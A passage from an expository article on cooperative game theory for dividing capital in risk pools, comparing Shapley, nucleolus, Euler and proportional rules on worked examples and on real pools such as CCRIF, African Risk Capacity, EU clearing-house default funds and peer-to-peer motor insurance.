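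The opposite results come from the part of the saving that depends on all three members, because merging leaves the rest of the pair's combined saving unchanged. In Example A, a saving of 3 appears only when all three take part. Two separate members get two-thirds of it, but a merged pair counts as one of two parties and gets half, so it loses 0.5. In Example B, the two pair savings overlap by 6, which is deducted from the members' shares. Members 1 and 3 bear 4 of this deduction when separate and 3 when merged, so they gain 1.

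| Rule | Example A, members 1 and 2: separate, merged | Example B, members 1 and 3: separate, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 13, 13.5 | 18, 17 |
| Nucleolus | 12, 13.5 | 20, 17 |
| Euler rule | 7, 7 | 20, 20 |
| Proportional to expected loss | 12.38, 12.38 | 16, 16 |

The incentive to merge is stronger under the nucleolus. Members 1 and 3 of Example B get no saving while they compete to hedge member 2, but if they merge, the combined company has no competitor and gets half of the saving of 6. Insurers negotiating freely would have the same reason to merge, whatever rule the pool used.

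Splitting can also hurt the member that does it. If member 3 of Example A divides its portfolio into two identical halves, the halves together pay 96.17 under the Shapley value, up from 94. Each half can provide much of the hedge that members 1 and 2 need, so the two halves compete with each other.

The Euler rule removes the incentive because it charges every loss at prices that depend only on the pool's total. Merging two members doesn't change that total, so the merged member pays the sum of the two old charges, at least when no two states tie for the worst. Dividing capital in proportion to expected loss also removes the incentive, because the merged member's expected loss is the sum of the two old ones. Dividing it in proportion to stand-alone cost doesn't, because merging can reduce the members' combined stand-alone cost. If members 1 and 2 of Example B merge, that cost falls from 20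 to 14, and their charge falls from 16 to 14.

A pool that prefers the Shapley value can list portfolios, rather than their owners, as members in its contract. A change of ownership then affects who pays a portfolio's share of the capital but not the size of that share. The contract also needs to stop owners from moving policies between portfolios, because they could get the same gains that way.

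### Groups that misreport together

Members can also stay separate and change the cost table together. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, study two ways for a group to do this. The group can make its joint position look worse while every other figure stays the same. It can also move costs among its members and subgroups without changing its total or the cost any outsider adds to them.

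Suppose members 1 and 3 of Example B claim that member 1 has an extra expense of 2 unless it pools with member 3, who can handle the expense at no cost. The cost of member 1 alone rises from 10 to 12, and the cost of members 1 and 2 together rises from 14 to 16. The other figures don't change.

| Rule | Members 1 and 3 before the claim | After the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 9 + 9 = 18 | 10 + 8 = 18 |
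| Nucleolus | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10.67 + 8.67 = 19.33 |

Under the Shapley value, the claim lowers member 3's charge by 1 and raises member 1's by 1, so their combined charge doesn't change. Under the nucleolus, their combined charge falls by 0.67, and member 2 pays the difference. Basteck and Huettner prove that, except in pools of two, the Shapley value is the only rule that resists both kinds of manipulation, divides the full total, treats equals equally and charges nothing to a member who adds nothing. The nucleolus meets all of these conditions except resistance to internal reallocation. They conclude that the nucleolus protects a pool against groups that would leave, and the Shapley value against groups that stay and misrepresent their costs.

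Their proof covers all cost tables in which pooling never raises the total. Coherent measures can produce only some of these tables. The Shapley value still resists both manipulations on that smaller set, but the proof doesn't show that it is the only such rule there.

This resistance doesn't cover mergers, which change the list of members, or claims that change what an outsider adds. Suppose members 1 and 3 persuade the pool that member 2 hedges member 1 less well, so that members 1 and 2 appear to need 17 together instead of 14. The combined Shapley charge of members 1 and 3 then falls from 18 to 17.5. Member 2 may notice, because the false figure concerns its own contribution. In pools of three or more, the equal split is the only rule that also resists this kind of claim while dividing the full total and treating equals equally, and it uses only the total from the cost table.

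## How existing pools divide their capital

Countries that insure each other against hurricanes, banks that trade through a clearing house and drivers who share repair bills all build up joint capital. They divide it with simpler formulas than most of the methods described above, and some charge a group of members far more than that group would need alone.

### The Caribbean facility

CCRIF, the Caribbean's catastrophe insurance facility, opened in 2007, three years after Hurricane Ivan. It sells parametric insurance, which pays according to the loss a computer model calculates from an event's measured strength, so nobody has to assess the damage first. In July 2026 it had 39 members, including 19 Caribbean governments, 4 Central American governments and 15 electricity and water companies, according to *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026).

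The joint capital is a reserve that pays claims alongside reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. The accounts in CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) put total equity at $215 million at the end of May 2025, spread over a central fund and six portfolios. The largest portfolio insures Caribbean governments against hurricanes and earthquakes. In 2024/25 it divided each year's claims into three layers:

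- The portfolio paid the first $34 million.
- Reinsurers covered the next $201 million.
- The portfolio was liable for everything above $235 million, a level that the models expect claims to reach about once in 700 years.

If every policy had paid its maximum, claims would have reached $935 million. The portfolio began the year with equity of $90 million, so with its reinsurance it could have paid about $291 million, before counting that year's premiums and expenses. It relied on disasters not striking most members in the same year.

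The facility largely sets its own total capital. The legal minimum in the Cayman Islands, where it is licensed, is only $100,000, although the regulator can impose further conditions. The facility reports a probability of default below 0.1%.

Each government chooses how much cover to buy and how large a loss must be before the cover starts. These choices determine its premium, which CCRIF calculates from the contract's expected annual loss. The government also pays a one-off, non-refundable fee on joining, equal to its annual premium. This fee goes into the reserve, which also grows when premiums exceed claims and costs. Members' contributions to the capital therefore roughly follow their premiums.

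A price based on expected loss alone can fail both tests. Suppose two countries buy contracts with an expected annual loss of 1 each. Country 1's contract pays 10 with a probability of 10%, and country 2's pays 100 with a probability of 1%. The events are independent, and capital equals the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Alone, country 1 needs capital of 10 and country 2 needs 100. Together they need 101. Because their expected losses are equal, each pays 50.5. Country 1 pays about five times its ceiling of 10, and country 2 pays 40.5 less than its floor of 91.

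The problem is smaller when all contracts start paying at about the same frequency. In its early years the facility offered cover that started with a one-in-15-year hurricane or a one-in-20-year earthquake. But the formula still doesn't account for hedging. Its allocation in Example A, (6.03, 6.35, 94.62), is in the core, but the equal split it gives in Example B isn't.

CCRIF (2024) estimates that its premiums are 35 to 50% lower than members would pay if they bought cover individually. If that is right, each member is well below its ceiling. However, the estimate doesn't show whether groups of members are also below theirs, and the discount comes partly from shared running costs and better terms from reinsurers.

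### When donors supply the capital

Donors pay for part of the Caribbean facility. Its Central American portfolio had claims of $37.9 million in 2024/25. Reinsurers paid $30.5 million of these, and a World Bank grant reimbursed another $4 million. The portfolio ended the year with a profit of $1 million, but it would have lost $5.9 million without the $6.9 million it received in total from that grant.

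The water companies' portfolio depends on donors even more. The United Kingdom lent it $25 million, interest-free and repayable after 20 years, while it insured three companies for at most $8 million. If losses use up the portfolio's other funds, the amount it owes the United Kingdom falls. At the end of May 2025 the portfolio had no equity, so its members had no capital to divide.

African Risk Capacity, the African Union's mechanism, also relies on sponsors. *ARC Ltd. posts largest profit since inception in 2025 at $13.5m* (Jain, 2026) describes its insurance company as a hybrid mutual and reports premiums of $48.6 million for 2025. Germany and the United Kingdom oversee the company's strategy and arrange premium subsidies, according to Reinsurance News' *Fitch downgrades ARC's ratings on sustained earnings volatility*. The rating agency Fitch rated the company three notches above its own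 financial strength because it expected these sponsors to support the company. Fitch also expected them to provide more capital.

The total in Africa therefore depends heavily on how much two outside governments are willing to add. The member countries pay premiums. *Sovereign Catastrophe Risk Pools*, a World Bank brief for the G20, describes the premiums in such pools as reflecting each country's actual risk. Premiums that reflect risk can still fail either test, as the example of the two contracts shows.

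Donations also change what the tests mean, because a member can pay less than its floor without being subsidised by the other members. Suppose a donor gives Example A's pool 20 of the 107 it needs, and the members pay (3, 3, 81). Every group pays less than its ceiling. Member 3 pays 6 less than its floor, but the donor is subsidising all three members. Members 1 and 2 aren't subsidising member 3, because together they pay only 6, and they would pay at least 7 in any core split of the full 107.

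If a group that leaves the pool loses its part of the donation, the donation also works like an exit fee. Members can then stay for years under a split that would drive them out of a self-financing pool, until the donor stops paying. A pool that expects to become independent should test its formula on the full capital requirement.

### Admitting new regions

In 2014 the Caribbean facility became a company with legally separate portfolios, which allowed it to insure Central American governments. CCRIF's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the separation keeps the Caribbean members' accumulated reserves apart from the newcomers' reserves and risks. If one portfolio fails, its creditors have no claim on the others.

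This arrangement protects existing members from having their charges raised by a newcomer, but it gives up the capital saving. The portfolios share staff, suppliers and systems, but each must hold its own reserve, so money left over from a quiet year in Panama can't help pay for a hurricane in Jamaica.

Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing countries’ financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling*, estimated how much capital wider pools could save. They simulated 10,000 years of tropical cyclones and measured each country's risk by its average loss in the worst 0.5% of years. Their measure of diversification is

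1 − c(N) ÷ Σ c({i}),

the percentage of the members' separate requirements that pooling saves. It is 11% in Example A and 20% in Example B. An algorithm then searched for the countries that would give the highest percentage, using as few countries as possible.

| Pool | Existing members | Best within the region | Best worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean facility, expanded | 48% | 67% | 77% |
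| Pacific facility, expanded | 49% | 66% | 81% |
| New pool, Latin America and Caribbean | – | 75% | 80% |
| New pool, East Asia and Pacific | – | 66% | 75% |
| New pool, Sub-Saharan Africa | – | 50% | 70% |
| New pool, South Asia | – | 33% | 70% |

The Caribbean facility needs 52% of the capital that its members would need separately, and the best worldwide expansion would need 23%. The four new pools couldn't all reach their best figures at once, because some of them would need the same countries. Mexico, Jamaica and Viet Nam, for example, belong to the best worldwide pools for both South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa.

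Ciullo and colleagues also calculated what amounts to each country's Euler share as a percentage of its stand-alone cost, and suggest using this figure to derive fair premiums. Jamaica's figure is 94%, so under the Euler rule it would save only 6% in a pool that saves 48% overall, much as member 3 of Example A saves nothing. Regional expansion would lower Jamaica's figure to 60% and, in the Pacific, Papua New Guinea's from almost 100% to 9%.

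Because Jamaica dominates losses in the worst years, the first group to test in the Caribbean pool is all the members except Jamaica. If that group's premiums cover more capital than it would need alone, the smaller islands are paying for part of Jamaica's capital. The simulation can't show whether this happens, because it covers only cyclones and measures damage to whole economies, while the facility's policies pay nothing for small losses and cap the payout for large ones.

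The percentage saved is also a poor guide to whom a pool should admit. In Example B, members 1 and 2 save 30% together, and admitting member 3 lowers this to 20%, although the amount saved is still 6. Under a coherent measure, a new member can lower the percentage but never the total saving. The algorithm leaves out Anguilla, Saint Martin and two neighbours because the same storms hit them all. They could still join at no cost to the others if each paid its stand-alone cost, and the Caribbean facility was set up to serve small islands like these, with closely related risks.

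### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and completes the trade if either side defaults. Each member deposits margin to cover its own likely losses and also pays into a shared default fund. When a member defaults, the clearing house covers the loss first from that member's margin and fund contribution, then from some of its own capital, and only then from the other members' contributions.

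The European Union's regulation on clearing, EMIR, sets a minimum size for the fund. Under extreme but plausible market conditions, the fund must cover the default of the member to which the clearing house has the largest exposure, or of the second and third largest if their combined exposure is greater. The fund and the clearing house's other financial resources must together cover the default of the two largest. The clearing house runs stress tests to find the amount. EMIR also requires members' contributions to be proportional to their exposures.

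This formula can fail. Suppose two large members would each cause a loss of 10 beyond their margin, and four small members would each cause a loss of 1. The fund has to cover the two largest losses, so it needs 20. A group of members that applied the same rule on its own would need the sum of its two largest losses.

| | Each large member | Each small member | Four small members together |
|---|---|---|---|
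| Needed alone | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional to exposure | 8.33 | 0.83 | 3.33 |
| Shapley value | 9.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Under the proportional formula, no single member pays more than it would need alone. But the four small members together pay 3.33, when a fund for their own two largest losses would need only 2. Each large member pays less than its floor of 9, the amount by which it raises the fund's requirement from 11 to 20.

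We can easily find the Shapley value here by splitting the losses into layers. The fund has to cover the first 1 of two members' losses, and all six members share that 2 equally. The remaining 18 comes only from the large members, so each of them pays another 9. Costs of this kind are submodular, so the Shapley value is guaranteed to be in the core.

The choice of method also determines who bears the loss after a default. If both large members failed and the clearing house contributed none of its own capital, the small members would lose 3.33 under the proportional formula and 1.33 under the Shapley value.

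The small members might stay despite their complaint, because if they left they would have to set up their own clearing house and could no longer offset trades with the large members against each other. Those costs could easily exceed the 1.33 they would save. The floor may be the more relevant test for a regulator, because a large member that pays less than it adds to the fund has less reason to limit its exposure.

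### Peer-to-peer insurance

In peer-to-peer insurance, a group of people share losses through a digital platform. *Shapley risk sharing in peer-to-peer insurance* (Clemente, Levantesi and Piscopo, 2026) proposes a formula for what each member pays at the start of the year. The joint capital is the group's expected loss plus a safety margin, which is the value-at-risk of the loss above its expected level. The broker who runs the platform sets the total by choosing an acceptable probability that the capital won't be enough. Each member pays an equal part of the expected loss and a Shapley share of the margin.

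If the total loss L_N is normally distributed, their closed form for n members is

x_i = E[L_N] ÷ n + z × Cov(L_i, L_N) ÷ σ(L_N),

where z is 1.645 for a probability of 5%. The second term is an approximation to the Shapley value that they take from Hagan and colleagues. It is the covariance shortcut described earlier, so strictly speaking the formula applies the Euler rule.

The formula was tested on a simulated portfolio of 1,000 motor policies. Drivers average 0.05 claims a year and a claim costs €2,000 on average, so the expected loss averages €100 per driver. Claim costs have a standard deviation of €4,000. Individual claim rates vary widely, and a common factor moves them all slightly up or down together. Under these assumptions, the covariance is proportional to a driver's claim rate, so the formula divides the safety margin in proportion to expected loss.

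The reported contributions average €101.46, with a maximum of €121.19. Adjusting for the skewed distribution of losses raises these figures only to €101.60 and €123.20. But the published figures don't agree with the formula. The total loss has a standard deviation of about €32,000, so the margin should be about €52,700, or €52.70 per driver instead of €1.46. With average contributions of €101.46, the pool would run short in almost half of all years under the normal model, instead of in 5% of them.

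The calculation probably leaves out each driver's own variance, since the covariances alone give an average margin of about €1.28. This would also explain why, in one of the tests, doubling the variability of claim sizes lowers the highest contribution under the normal model from €121 to €111, when the formula should raise it.

### Do careful drivers pay too much?

The equal part can make low-risk members pay far more than they would in a pool of their own. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 drivers average 0.01 claims a year and the other 500 average 0.09, with everything else as before. Applying the formula in full gives:

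| | Low-risk driver | High-risk driver |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | €20 | €180 |
| Contribution in the joint pool | €110.53 | €194.79 |
| Contribution in a pool of similar drivers | €52.94 | €279.80 |

The low-risk drivers pay more than twice what they would pay as a separate group. The equal part of the contribution causes the whole increase, because their share of the safety margin falls from €32.94 in a separate pool to €10.53 in the joint one. If each driver paid their own expected loss instead of the equal part, the contributions would be €30.53 for low-risk drivers and €274.79 for high-risk drivers, and both groups would gain from pooling.

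At the end of the year, the pool refunds any surplus or collects any shortfall. If the actual total loss is ℓ, member i receives

x_i − ℓ ÷ n,

and pays that amount instead when it is negative. Each member's net payment is therefore ℓ ÷ n, whatever the initial contribution was. The Shapley part affects only how much money each driver ties up during the year, and the refund cancels it. On average a low-risk driver pays €100 for losses of €20, while a high-risk driver pays €100 for losses of €180.

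In the example, low-risk drivers make larger extra payments than high-risk drivers, although Clemente and colleagues argue that the mechanism makes higher-risk members bear more of the cost in bad years. If losses reach €200,000, every driver pays a total of €200, so a low-risk driver has to add €89.47 and a high-risk driver only €5.21. In the worst of their million simulated years, drivers had to add an average of €1,588 each.

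They defend the equal part as an expression of mutual support, and treat smaller groups as a device for calculating shares, not as pools that could really form. That is reasonable for a group that has agreed to help its weaker members. But they also say membership is typically voluntary, and platforms could easily offer low-risk drivers their own pool.

Their own condition for joining shows how uneven the appeal is. Someone whose aversion to risk is γ joins if

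x_i ≤ E[L_i] + (γ ÷ 2) × Var(L_i).

In the example, low-risk drivers would join only if they were about 55 times as risk-averse as high-risk drivers. This condition compares the pool only with having no insurance, so an ordinary insurer that charged low-risk drivers €40 each could still attract those who meet it.

### Reasons for the simple formulas

The clearest documented reason for basing prices on each member's own risk is to avoid disputes about subsidies. CCRIF has written that linking the cost of cover directly to the risk transferred rules out cross-subsidies and treats all participants alike. For countries that issue catastrophe bonds together, the OECD's *Sharing disaster risk among countries* recommends a detailed risk assessment of each country, so that each can have its own price and none subsidises another without wanting to.

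Here "no cross-subsidy" means only that countries with higher expected losses pay more, which is narrower than Faulhaber's definition. Country 1 in the example above could still reasonably claim that it was subsidising country 2.

Incentives are another documented reason for choosing a method. The World Bank expects a price on risk to encourage countries to reduce it, and Bollmann and Wang (2019), in *International Catastrophe Pooling for Extreme Weather*, recommend explicit discounts for countries that do. Clemente and colleagues chose value-at-risk for ease of calculation, because it gives a formula that anyone can apply, while most other measures would require simulation. European clearing houses use a method set by law.

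Only the last two reasons favour a simple formula in particular, because Shapley and Euler charges also put a price on risk.

### Have unfair shares driven members out?

The documented threats to pool membership are unaffordable premiums and missed payouts, not the division of capital. The World Bank says one of the main challenges for catastrophe pools is uncertainty about whether countries will pay their premiums from year to year. Many governments don't include premiums in their regular budgets, and they face political pressure when a disaster strikes but the policy doesn't pay. The Caribbean facility's 2024/25 accounts show about $4.1 million in overdue premiums for its two largest portfolios.

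Hurricane Melissa was a rough test of whether members would stay. In October 2025 the facility owed Jamaica $91.9 million, its largest payout to one country for a single storm. Its reserves were $141 million at the end of May 2026, compared with equity of $215 million a year earlier, although the two figures may be defined differently. Membership still rose, from 35 in the 2024/25 report to 39, and *CCRIF lifts coverage 9% to $1.57bn for current policy year* (Wells, 2026) reports that members bought more cover than the year before.

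This is weak evidence that the shares are fair. A dissatisfied country can stay in the pool and buy less cover, and Ciullo and colleagues note that members sometimes do so to lower their premiums. Only 30 of the 35 members in the 2024/25 report had cover that year. Leaving is also expensive, even for a group that pays too much, because its members can't recover their entry fees. A trust owns the facility's shares, so the group would have to build a new reserve from nothing.
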